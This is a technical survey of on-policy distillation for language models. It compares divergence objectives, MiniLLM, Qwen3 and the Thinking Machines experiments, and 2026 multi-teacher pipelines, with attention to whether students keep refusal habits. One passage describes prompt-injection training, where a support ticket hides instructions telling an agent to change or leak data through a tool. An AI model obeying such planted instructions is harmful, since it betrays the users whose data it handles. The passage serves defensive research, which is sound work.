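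The method has since spread to much larger models. Thinking Machines built its 2025 version on this work, and Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) describes software for teachers with more than 100 billion parameters. But the size of the advantage in 2023 doesn't reliably predict how much these models will gain. Piskorz and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the best on-policy and off-policy configurations for a one-billion-parameter student. Longer texts could change the result in either direction, because they let more of the student's errors accumulate but also lead to prefixes where the teacher's guidance is worse.

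The case against forward KL also depended on the student being much weaker than the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman show that once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining divergence. A student too weak to match the teacher therefore ends up more random than the teacher. For example, if the teacher's entropy is 0.5 nats and the student can't reduce the divergence below 0.3, the student's entropy will be 0.8. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but it can also raise it when the task is far too hard for the student.

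Reverse KL is now a common choice for on-policy distillation, according to *E²-OPSD* (2026), though researchers still try mixtures, with conflicting results. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, a 1.5-billion-parameter student learning competition mathematics did best with reverse KL. JSD was moderately stable, and training with forward KL collapsed. In *DOPD* (2026), JSD beat both KL measures. *DOPD* also found that matching the full distribution worked best, followed by matching only the most likely tokens, then sampled-token scoring. The better-performing options needed more memory.

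The most relevant comparison for dispositions is in *EOPSA* (2026), which used self-distillation to make a model safer. Forward KL gave the best average results for both safety and reasoning, ahead of reverse KL, JSD(0.5) and sampled-token scoring. This is surprising if forward KL tends to leave a student complying with requests its teacher would refuse. Self-distillation may be an exception because the student has as many parameters as its teacher, so it can match the teacher more closely and its output becomes less random as a result. Zucchet and Linderman suggest another reason. Giving the teacher extra information lowers its entropy, and in their self-distillation experiments the divergence settings that counteracted this worked best.

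## MiniLLM: reverse KL as a reinforcement learning objective

GKD corrects each token the student writes but doesn't account for how that token changes the prefixes that come next. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes this effect by minimising the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over complete replies, which makes distillation a reinforcement learning problem. The reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it, plus an entropy bonus that discourages the student from always writing the same thing.

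### The gradient over a whole trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of its token scores. Let r_t be the score of token t, which is ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) as before, and let L be the number of tokens. Then:

reverse KL = −E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L]

E stands for the average over trajectories the student writes. A change in the student's parameters changes how often the student writes each trajectory. It also changes the scores, since every score contains the student's own probability, but this second effect averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible trajectories must sum to one. The direction that reduces reverse KL is therefore:

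E[ Σ_t (r₁ + … + r_L) · ∇ ln S(token t) ]

Here ∇ ln S(token t) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token t more likely at its prefix. The scores of the tokens before t drop out as well. They are constants by the time the student draws token t, and a constant times ∇ ln S averages to zero over the tokens the student might draw. This leaves:

E[ Σ_t R_t · ∇ ln S(token t) ], where R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_L

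The update thus credits each token with its own score and the scores of all later tokens. Gu and colleagues' formula has R_t − 1 in place of R_t. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that dropping the −1 leaves the average update unchanged but can change the noise.

In the earlier example, the student opened half its replies with "Sure", followed by a gap of 2 nats, and half with "Sorry", followed by no gap. Suppose the teacher also uses each opening half the time. Both openings then score zero, so GKD doesn't change their probabilities. The full gradient also credits "Sure" with the scores of the tokens after it, which total −2 on average, so "Sure" becomes less likely. If the student can't improve what it writes after "Sure", it ends up using that opening only 12% of the time. This minimizes the total divergence, but if "Sorry" begins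 a refusal, the student now refuses 88% of the time, while the teacher refuses 50% of the time.

Di and colleagues derive a geometric mean for a student with several teachers, and it needs a similar correction. Over whole trajectories, each token is also weighted by a sum over all its possible continuations. This weight is largest where the teachers assign similar probabilities to those continuations.

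### Three devices that kept training stable

R_t can be a sum of hundreds of random scores, so updates based on it are noisy. Gu and colleagues also found that small students learned to write very short replies or repeated phrases, which the teacher scored highly. MiniLLM uses three techniques to address these problems.

Single-step decomposition splits R_t into r_t and the later scores. The algorithm computes the exact average of r_t over the whole vocabulary instead of relying on the one token the student drew, so only the later scores depend on sampling.

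With teacher-mixed sampling, the algorithm draws each token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities, which makes degenerate text rarer. Each term in the update needs a weight to correct for the teacher's share. The exact weight is a product of ratios, one for each token so far, of the student's probability to the blended probability. Each ratio can be as high as 1.25 (1/0.8), so after 100 tokens the product could reach about 5 billion. Gu and colleagues keep only the current token's ratio, which makes the update less noisy but biased.

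Length normalization divides the sum of later scores by the number of later tokens. Scores are negative on average, so without this step a longer reply tends to have a lower total.

Gu and colleagues removed one technique at a time while distilling a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model into one with 125 million parameters. Rouge-L measures how much of a reference reply's wording a model reproduces in the same order.

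| Version | Rouge-L, validation | Rouge-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| All three devices | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| No single-step decomposition | 27.0 | 23.7 |
| No teacher-mixed sampling | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| No length normalization | 17.4 | 14.7 |

Reverse KL fell during training even in the versions that wrote bad text. Suppose the teacher leaves a reply empty 1% of the time. A student that always leaves it empty has a reverse KL of ln 100 = 4.6 nats, while a student that writes 200-token answers with a gap of 0.1 nats per token has 20 nats, so the objective favours the student that never answers. Two of the devices therefore do more than aid optimisation, because they steer training away from poor solutions that the objective favours.

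### Instruction following, calibration and diversity

Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned each teacher on about 12,500 instructions with human-written replies from the Dolly dataset. They compared MiniLLM with three other methods: SFT on the human replies, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on those replies, and SFT on the teacher's replies. GPT-4 then rated each student's answers to 500 held-out instructions. The scores below give each student's total rating as a percentage of the total for the reference replies.

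| Student | Teacher and its score | SFT, human replies | Matching probabilities | SFT, teacher replies | MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 760M | GPT-2 1.5B, 58.4 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 54.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B, 70.3 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 |
| OPT 2.7B | OPT 13B, 70.3 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | OPT 13B, 70.3 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B, 79.0 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

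MiniLLM led by 1.2 to 8 points here, but by only 0.3 with a 340-million-parameter GPT-2 student. On another set of instructions, human judges preferred the LLaMA student trained with MiniLLM to those trained with older methods, and rated it about as good as its teacher. MiniLLM's advantage disappeared when the reference reply was five tokens or shorter. Gu and colleagues suggest that a small student can cover everything the teacher might say in such a short reply, so the choice between forward and reverse KL makes little difference.

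The MiniLLM paper also measured how much extra error the student made because it was continuing its own text. With the older methods, this error kept growing as the text got longer, while with MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens. This is direct evidence that training reduced exposure bias. However, MiniLLM differs from the older methods in where the training text comes from, which divergence it uses and how it credits a token for its effect on later tokens, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. The ratings also combine helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, so they don't separately measure the student's tendency to follow instructions.

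To measure calibration, Gu and colleagues gave the LLaMA models two classification tasks and compared each model's confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Task | Teacher | Matching probabilities | SFT, teacher replies | MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (SST2) | 0.025 | 0.191 | 0.243 | 0.099 |
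| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0.356 | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.502 |

MiniLLM kept more of the teacher's calibration, though its calibration error on sentiment was still four times the teacher's. Calibration is related to caution, but these tests measured only the probabilities of the label words, not whether the student hedges when it is unsure.

The MiniLLM student's replies appeared to stay diverse. On the Dolly test, 99.0% of their four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 99.3% for the teacher and 99.5% after SFT. But a model can vary its wording across a test set and still answer any one prompt the same way every time. Gu and colleagues did not measure variety across repeated answers to one prompt, arguing that one correct answer is enough for many uses. Finding out whether a student has kept a habit its teacher shows only sometimes would require that measurement.

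### Leaving out the later tokens

Most current implementations credit a token only with its own score, according to Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. They replace R_t with r_t, and so drop this term from the gradient:

E[ Σ_t (r_{t+1} + … + r_L) · ∇ ln S(token t) ]

This term made "Sure" less likely in the example. Without it, the update is biased for reducing reverse KL over whole trajectories, although it is still correct for the reverse KL at each prefix separately. The two objectives are easy to confuse because they can have the same value. Piskorz and colleagues prove that, for texts of a fixed length, the token-level reverse KLs on student text add up to the trajectory-level reverse KL. But the usual update, which omits this term, follows only part of the gradient of that sum.

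In exchange, the updates are less noisy. Fu and colleagues assume that the scores and ∇ ln S are bounded. For a text of L tokens, a token-level update then adds up L bounded terms, so its variance is at most proportional to L². If every token is credited with the whole trajectory's score, each term can be L times larger, and the limit is proportional to L⁴. These are worst cases, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

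Fu and colleagues tested this effect by training a network of about 4,000 parameters to move a point along a line. One task was to move the point from +2 to −3, and the other was its mirror image. A discount factor controlled how much credit each move received for later scores, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With no credit for later scores, the student consistently moved towards both targets. With full credit, it often drifted and settled in the wrong place, and in several runs high discount factors made the gradient variance at least ten times larger. The task is far simpler than writing text, but it shows that giving full credit can produce a worse student even though the update is less biased.

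The bias may even help when training dispositions such as refusal, because a token-level update moves the student's refusal rate towards the teacher's even if the student writes the rest of the response badly.

### One token or the teacher's top 32

Judging each position by a single sampled token introduces noise, which remains even when later scores are left out. *KL for a KL* (2026) points out that matching the student's and teacher's distributions over the entire vocabulary removes this noise. Fu and colleagues tried a compromise that needs less computation. They compared the two models only on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, after rescaling each model's probabilities to sum to one within that set.

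The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker3, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On five mathematics benchmarks, the student averaged 28.2% before training and the teacher averaged 56.0%. Sampled-token scoring raised the student to 36.4%, and the top-32 method raised it to 41.7%. Most of the difference between the two methods arose because the models can split the same special marker into different tokens, so the teacher penalises correct output. With those tokens masked, sampled-token scoring raised the student to 40.7%.

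The top-32 runs also sampled student text differently, drawing only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9. A separate test on one set of competition problems isolated this choice:

| Scoring | Unrestricted sampling | Likely tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Teacher's top 32 | 17.7% | 23.6% |

The top-32 method was worse by itself and better only with restricted sampling. When training alternated between mathematics and household tasks in a text game, the method raised the mathematics average from 34.8% to 41.7%. But adding the student's sampled token to the 32 reduced that average to 26.9%, below the student's starting score. Fu and colleagues treat the ranking of these variants as preliminary.

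The choice also affects which behaviours training can remove. Suppose the student gives probability 0.9 to an opening outside the teacher's top 32. The top-32 comparison has no direct effect on that opening, and its loss could be zero if the two models agree on the other tokens. Sampled-token scoring would penalise the opening heavily each time the student wrote it. This is mainly a risk for unusual openings, because a common word such as "Sure" would probably be among the 32.

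### The case against reverse KL

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL works badly where the teacher is uncertain. In mathematics, these are often positions where several next steps are reasonable. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one and found that tokens with an entropy of at least 1.0 made up 18.5% of what the teacher wrote but only 6.8% of what the student wrote.

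They also found reverse KL unstable in a simulation with 80 possible tokens, five of which the teacher favoured. The student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. Part of this difference comes from the set-up. Favoured tokens that are next to each other in rank differ in probability by a factor of only 1.2 for the uncertain teacher, compared with almost 2 for the confident one, so less noise can swap them.

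Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, which is roughly 15 to 20% of positions. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it improved on standard on-policy distillation as follows:

| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in problems solved at least once in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.16 points | 1.37 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.99 points | 2.39 points |
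| Qwen3 4B | 1.80 points | 5.05 points |

The gains are larger in the last column, as one would expect if the student kept more ways of approaching a problem. With a general reward for entropy, the student stayed about as random overall but matched the teacher less closely at the uncertain positions. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL everywhere, still on the student's own text, did not help consistently. Forward KL scored 67.2% against reverse KL's 67.8% on one benchmark, and 9.2% against 8.3% on another. Jin and colleagues therefore make a better case for combining the two than for abandoning reverse KL.

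In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) question whether the size of a token's score matters. They gave a token +1 if the teacher assigned it a higher probability than the student did, and −1 if lower. Across seven teacher–student pairs in mathematics and programming, average benchmark scores stayed within one point of those with reverse KL. A 4-billion-parameter student learning mathematics scored 65.1% with this method and 64.1% with reverse KL. In programming, the figures were 55.2% and 55.4%.

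They then rewarded only the tokens to which the teacher gave more than about 2.2 times the student's probability. Fewer than 1.5% of all tokens met this threshold, but the mathematics student still reached 64.5%. When they gave every token a reward of +1, including those the student already overused, the student's score fell to 40.3%, below the 42.0% it started with.

Lin, Long and colleagues explain that the student keeps returning to similar prefixes. If one update moves a probability too far, the sign reverses next time, so many small corrections can replace one precise one. The +1/−1 rule therefore still moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, the corrections stop only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The experiments show that training can work without the size of the log ratio, but not that it can work without matching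 the student to the teacher.

### A disposition the teacher shows part of the time

None of these experiments tested what happens to a behaviour like refusal when the teacher shows it only sometimes. The mathematics suggests some answers, but they are inferences.

If the teacher refuses each request with 30% probability, a student that can represent this should learn to do the same under forward or reverse KL, since each is zero only when the two models match. So reverse KL, though "mode-seeking", does not always eliminate the teacher's less common behaviors.

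A problem arises when the student can't distinguish between requests that the teacher treats differently. Suppose the teacher refuses 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, but a small student has to use one refusal rate for both. As with a student that has two teachers, forward KL gives the average of the two rates, and reverse KL gives their rescaled geometric mean, which favours the more common behaviour.

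| Share of requests that are dangerous | Teacher's overall refusal rate | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 91% |

Reverse KL would therefore suppress a cautious habit that the teacher shows on a minority of the training prompts, and exaggerate one it shows on most. In the middle row, the student matches the teacher's overall refusal rate but refuses half the harmless requests and accepts half the dangerous ones, so measuring only the overall rate would miss these errors.

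Crediting later tokens could distort the rate much more, because it favours whichever behaviour the student copies most accurately. A stock refusal is short and easy to copy. Suppose the teacher refuses 20% of the time with a sentence the student can reproduce exactly, and otherwise gives a long answer that the student can match only to within 10 nats. Reverse KL over whole trajectories is then lowest when the student refuses more than 99.9% of the time. Length normalization should weaken this effect.

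Training only on the largest disagreements can also leave smaller ones uncorrected. If a teacher refuses 30% of requests, a student trained with the 2.2-fold threshold would stop receiving corrections at about 13% if it started below the teacher's rate, and could stop at about 69% if it started above. Mathematics scores might not reveal this gap in refusal rates.

Self-distillation could compound any such loss. When Zucchet and Linderman used reverse KL with a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher, the student's entropy collapsed because each loss of variety carried over into the next teacher. A cautious habit that became slightly rarer in each round could disappear in the same way.

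## Qwen3 and the post-training pipelines that followed

Alibaba's Qwen team used on-policy distillation to finish training six of the language models it released in 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines then set out to reproduce the result, and other developers have since used the method to merge up to a dozen specialist models into one.

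### Two phases for the smaller models

The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages after learning from raw text. They trained first on long worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More SFT taught them to answer with or without visible reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following and style.

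The six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these stages and went through two phases of distillation:

1. In the off-policy phase, the teachers answered prompts with and without visible reasoning, and the student trained on their answers.
2. In the on-policy phase, the student answered prompts in one of the two modes. Training then moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

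To test the second phase, Yang and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming prompts. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
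|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

The 1,800 hours don't include the compute used to make the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. A developer without a strong teacher would have to obtain one first. The comparison also lacked a third student that continued with off-policy distillation, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from training on the student's own text and how much from further training under a strong teacher.

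Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning changed neither figure. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each gain is a single problem.

The smaller models also had to learn their behaviour from their teachers, because they did not go through the last round of reinforcement learning. That round raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.7 to 98.9 on a test of switching reasoning on and off when asked, and from 61.3 to 68.1 on a test of noticing that a question is counterfactual instead of inventing an answer. The 8B comparison covers neither behaviour. The Qwen team's "alignment" tests measure instruction following, human preference and writing quality, but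 not refusal.

### The Thinking Machines replication

In October 2025, Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a simpler procedure:

1. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no assistant training, on 400,000 prompts with answers by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. It then scored 60% on AIME 2024.
2. At each on-policy step, the student answered about 500 prompts, four times each.
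3. The teacher scored every token the student had written, using the usual log ratio.
4. A standard reinforcement learning update used that score as the token's reward, with no credit for later tokens. Giving such credit had not improved results.
5. After about 150 steps, or 77,000 prompts, the student reached 70%.

Lu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B was itself one of the six models for which the Qwen team had used on-policy distillation as the final stage of training. When comparing computation, Lu and colleagues counted the teacher's share as if they had used the larger model.

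They put the saving at "9-30×" relative to continuing with SFT. The figures below are in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| More SFT, to about 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

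On-policy distillation uses 0.84 + 0.82 = 1.66 units of compute. If the teacher's answers already exist, continuing with SFT uses only the student's 15 units, 9 times as much. If the teacher has to write the answers first, SFT uses 34 + 15 = 49 units, about 30 times as much. Thinking Machines also estimates that on-policy distillation takes 18 times fewer GPU hours when the answers already exist, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel.

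Both ends of the range depend on the extrapolated row. For that row, Lu and colleagues extended the trend from smaller amounts of data, in which each doubling adds about the same number of points, instead of training the student on 2 million prompts. They regard this as generous to SFT, since the trend might stall before 70%. They didn't run the reinforcement learning either, but took the Qwen team's figure of 17,920 GPU hours and judged that it would cost about as much as SFT on 2 million prompts.

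The range also covers only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Both routes need the initial SFT, and including it in both totals reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. The saving is still large, but a developer starting from a base model should expect it to be closer to 4 times than 30.

### Copying what reinforcement learning has found

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher and the original base model as the student. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score, and distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches, so Thinking Machines estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

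Their explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on search, trying many small variations of a strategy before it finds a good one, while distillation copies only the final strategy. Distillation therefore saves computation only when someone has already done the search.

The student could represent this teacher exactly, and the reverse KL between them fell almost to zero. A student that matches its teacher this closely on a set of prompts has copied nearly all of the teacher's behavior on those prompts, including habits that nobody intended to pass on. But the experiment measured only mathematics, so the match might not extend to other kinds of prompt.

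Lu and colleagues then repeated the distillation with a single prompt, which asked for the limit of an expression with two cube roots. The student answered it 256 times in each of 20 steps, for a total of 5,120 trajectories, and came close to its teacher's AIME 2024 score. Repeating one problem in reinforcement learning often just teaches the model the answer, but in distillation, different attempts at one prompt can produce thousands of different prefixes for the teacher to grade.

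One calculus problem can't teach the geometry and number theory in AIME, so the student presumably learned a general way of working through problems, which the base model could already manage some of the time. A disposition such as caution or carelessness might spread from a few prompts in the same way. However, this result comes from one prompt in one subject, and the teacher came from the same base model as the student.

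### Several teachers for one student

If distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each skill, then distill them all into one model. This method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, is meant to avoid a "see-saw", in which training one model for several skills improves some and damages others.

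Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. SFT produces a general model, and separate training runs then produce specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In the last stage, the student answers prompts from all these domains, and only the specialist for a prompt's domain scores the answer:

score = ln(probability under that domain's teacher / student's probability) + α · reward

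The reward is a grade for the whole answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, and α sets how much it counts.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
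| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student roughly matched its specialists in mathematics and programming, but closed only a third of the gap in web research. The decline in creative writing is more worrying for dispositions, because the best available teacher there was the student's own starting version, and matching it required no change. Training on the other domains probably changed how the student wrote, and could change how it refuses requests in the same way.

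Routing creates a second risk, because the safety specialist grades only the student's responses to prompts that the developer has labelled as safety prompts. If a request for malware goes to the coding specialist, the student learns to respond as that specialist would, and training to finish coding tasks may have made the specialist less likely to refuse. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* lists conflicts between domain behaviours among the problems such a system has to resolve.

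Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model distilled from its own earlier versions. The model learned reasoning, agent work and general conversation in successive rounds of reinforcement learning, and each round weakened some of what it had learned before. In a final distillation stage, the versions saved at the end of earlier stages served as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. Thinking Machines had also used an earlier version of a model as the teacher, to restore instruction following in a company assistant. The teacher's probabilities score each answer directly, so GLM-5 needed only one answer per prompt in this stage, whereas its reasoning stage had compared 32.

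### Distillation or averaging

Another way to combine specialists is to average their parameters, which takes less compute because it needs no training. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the see-saw effect to this method, among others, because averaging can break up structures that a specialist depends on.

A model that multiplies its input by a × b shows how this can happen. One specialist has a = 4 and b = 1, and another has a = 1 and b = 4, so both multiply by 4. Averaging their parameters gives a = b = 2.5, so the resulting model multiplies by 6.25. Distillation compares the models' outputs, so two teachers that agree can't produce a student that differs from both in this way.

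The problem is smaller when the specialists start from the same model and stay close to it, and averaging can work well in practice. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a plain average of several image-and-text specialists scored 67.6 before any further training. That was 9.5 points above the model they came from, and about as high as that model got through distillation. Fifty updates of distillation then raised the averaged model to about 69.8.

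Averaging produced most of the gain in that experiment, and distillation made up part of the remaining gap. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise uses an averaged model only as a starting point, because starting there makes the student's text more like what the teachers would write. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) proposes averaging in place of a preparatory round of SFT on mixed data. None of these results concerns refusal or honesty. An averaged model applies a weakened version of the safety specialist's changes to every prompt, which might protect it from routing errors or might leave it too weakly trained to refuse.

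### Where developers use it in late 2026

By mid-2026, on-policy distillation was replacing whole stages of training. DeepSeek used it to merge more than ten specialist models into the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used before (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek matches all of it, because sampled-token scoring gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. To save memory, it stores the teacher's last internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes full-distribution matching. NVIDIA, however, found in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that full matching consistently did worse than sampled-token scoring on some agent tasks. *Motif 3* (2026) also uses sampled tokens,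 although its software supports both methods.

*Micius-Flash* (2026) compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups all other tokens into one extra category, so the student is still corrected when it opens with a token outside the 32. If the student assigns probability 0.9 to such a token and the teacher assigns 0.01 to the whole category, the forward KL is at least 2.2 nats.

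The place of distillation in the sequence also varies. It usually comes last or nearly last, as in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It comes before reinforcement learning in the agent model for personal devices described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and in the lightweight models of Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes using distillation only for the smaller of two model sizes.

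| Report (second half of 2026) | Place in training | What the teachers pass on |
|---|---|---|
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, July | After training the specialists | Software engineering, agent reasoning, terminal use, web coding, general knowledge |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, July | After training the specialists | Twelve domains |
| *Motif 3*, August | After training the specialists | Seven domains |
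| *Pistis Technical Report*, September | Combined with reinforcement learning, 9B models only | Reasoning and agent skills |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October | After reinforcement learning, larger model only | Agent work, reasoning, vision, chat quality, abstaining when unsure |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B*, October | Between SFT and reinforcement learning | General behaviour of one teacher |
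| *Micius-Flash*, November | After SFT | Four task categories |

These are developers that publish their training methods, so the list can't show how common the method is among those that don't.

Almost all these pipelines train the student on fixed text before it starts learning from its own. NVIDIA found this step important when a specialist teacher had trained on different data from the student. Nemotron 3 Ultra's BrowseComp score rose from 31.0 to 44.4 when a short round of SFT on data like the teachers' preceded on-policy distillation, but only to 33.0 without that round. Fewer reports directly compare on-policy and off-policy training. In the Pistis report's comparison on a geometry test, the on-policy student scored 65.7 and the off-policy student 65.4.

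Nemotron 3.5 Super is an example of how carefully developers now control each teacher's influence. In the first of two rounds, 35% of prompts went to the agent teacher, 25% to the reasoning teacher, 20% to an alignment teacher trained on human preferences, and 15% to a vision teacher. The other 5% went to a frozen copy of the student, which has no effect until the student drifts away from it, and then pulls the student back. NVIDIA used two rounds because some skills peaked within a few steps and then declined.

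In the second round, NVIDIA replaced each teacher's probability with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student, which limits the penalty a token can receive. If the student gives a token probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the ordinary score is −2.48, but the blended score is −0.20, and no score can fall below −0.22. Training still moves the student towards the teacher, but with smaller corrections. For a behaviour that the teacher almost never shows, such as complying with a dangerous request, a short run might end before these add up to the large correction that the ordinary score would give.

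### Safety teachers without safety scores

Two of these developers trained a teacher for safety. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a language model graded answers against written safety criteria. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained a teacher to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a support ticket that contains instructions to change or leak data with another tool. NVIDIA kept only attacks that had already fooled a smaller model, and a program checked whether the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted.

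That check would be easy to run on the student before and after distillation. But the 11 tests in NVIDIA's before-and-after table don't include prompt injection, and none of the 12 in Xiaomi's table concerns safety. The section of *GLM-5* on its final stage gives no scores. Nemotron 3.5 Super had no safety specialist, and its safety examples came earlier, during SFT. Its main results table covers only the finished model and includes no test of refusal or prompt injection.

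*Nemotron 3 Ultra* comes closest to measuring a disposition. One of its teachers had learned to abstain when uncertain, and the "non-hallucination" score measures how often a model avoids a wrong answer when it can't give the right one.

| Test | Student before | Student after two rounds | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucination (OmniScience) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
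| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Expert-level questions (HLE) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student learned most of its teacher's caution but very little of its expert knowledge. According to NVIDIA, this is because the method works best when the student already produces the right behaviour some of the time and the teacher only has to make it more frequent. Before distillation, the student already avoided a wrong answer in almost half of the cases that called for caution, but expert questions may need reasoning that it hardly ever writes. This fits the prediction that reverse KL strengthens a tendency the student already partly has.

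It is weaker evidence that on-policy training was responsible. NVIDIA did not train a second student on the same teacher's written answers, and the brief SFT beforehand may have contributed. A model can also raise its non-hallucination score by abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly, and the table does not show how many the student got right before and after.

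## Restoring an assistant's behaviour after retraining

A company can train an assistant on its internal documents so that it knows them, but the extra training tends to damage behaviour the model learned earlier. Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines tested whether they could repair the damage by using the model from before the extra training as a teacher. Unlike the developers that trained safety teachers, they measured the behaviour before and after distillation.

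### The company assistant

The starting model was Qwen3-8B, which already worked as an assistant. One test asked about the company's documents, which the model had never seen. The other, IF-eval, measures whether a model obeys precise instructions, for example about the format of its answer. The experiment had three steps:

1. Qwen3-8B answered prompts from Tulu 3, a broad public collection of chat and instruction prompts.
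2. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixes of company documents and these chat answers.
3. The model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat answered Tulu 3 prompts again, and the original Qwen3-8B scored every token. This step used no documents.

| Model | Company questions | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
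| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost on IF-eval. The final model scored 38 points higher than the one trained on documents alone, but the 70/30 model already had a 34-point lead before distillation. Most of the difference therefore came from the chat data, which is off-policy text written by the original model.

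The score on company questions also rose five points, although the teacher got only 18% of them right. The teacher can't have supplied the missing facts, so the student probably became better at answering questions with what it had already learned. It may have kept its knowledge because the Tulu 3 prompts had nothing to do with the company. If the prompts had asked about the documents, the teacher would have given many true answers a low probability, because it had never seen those documents.

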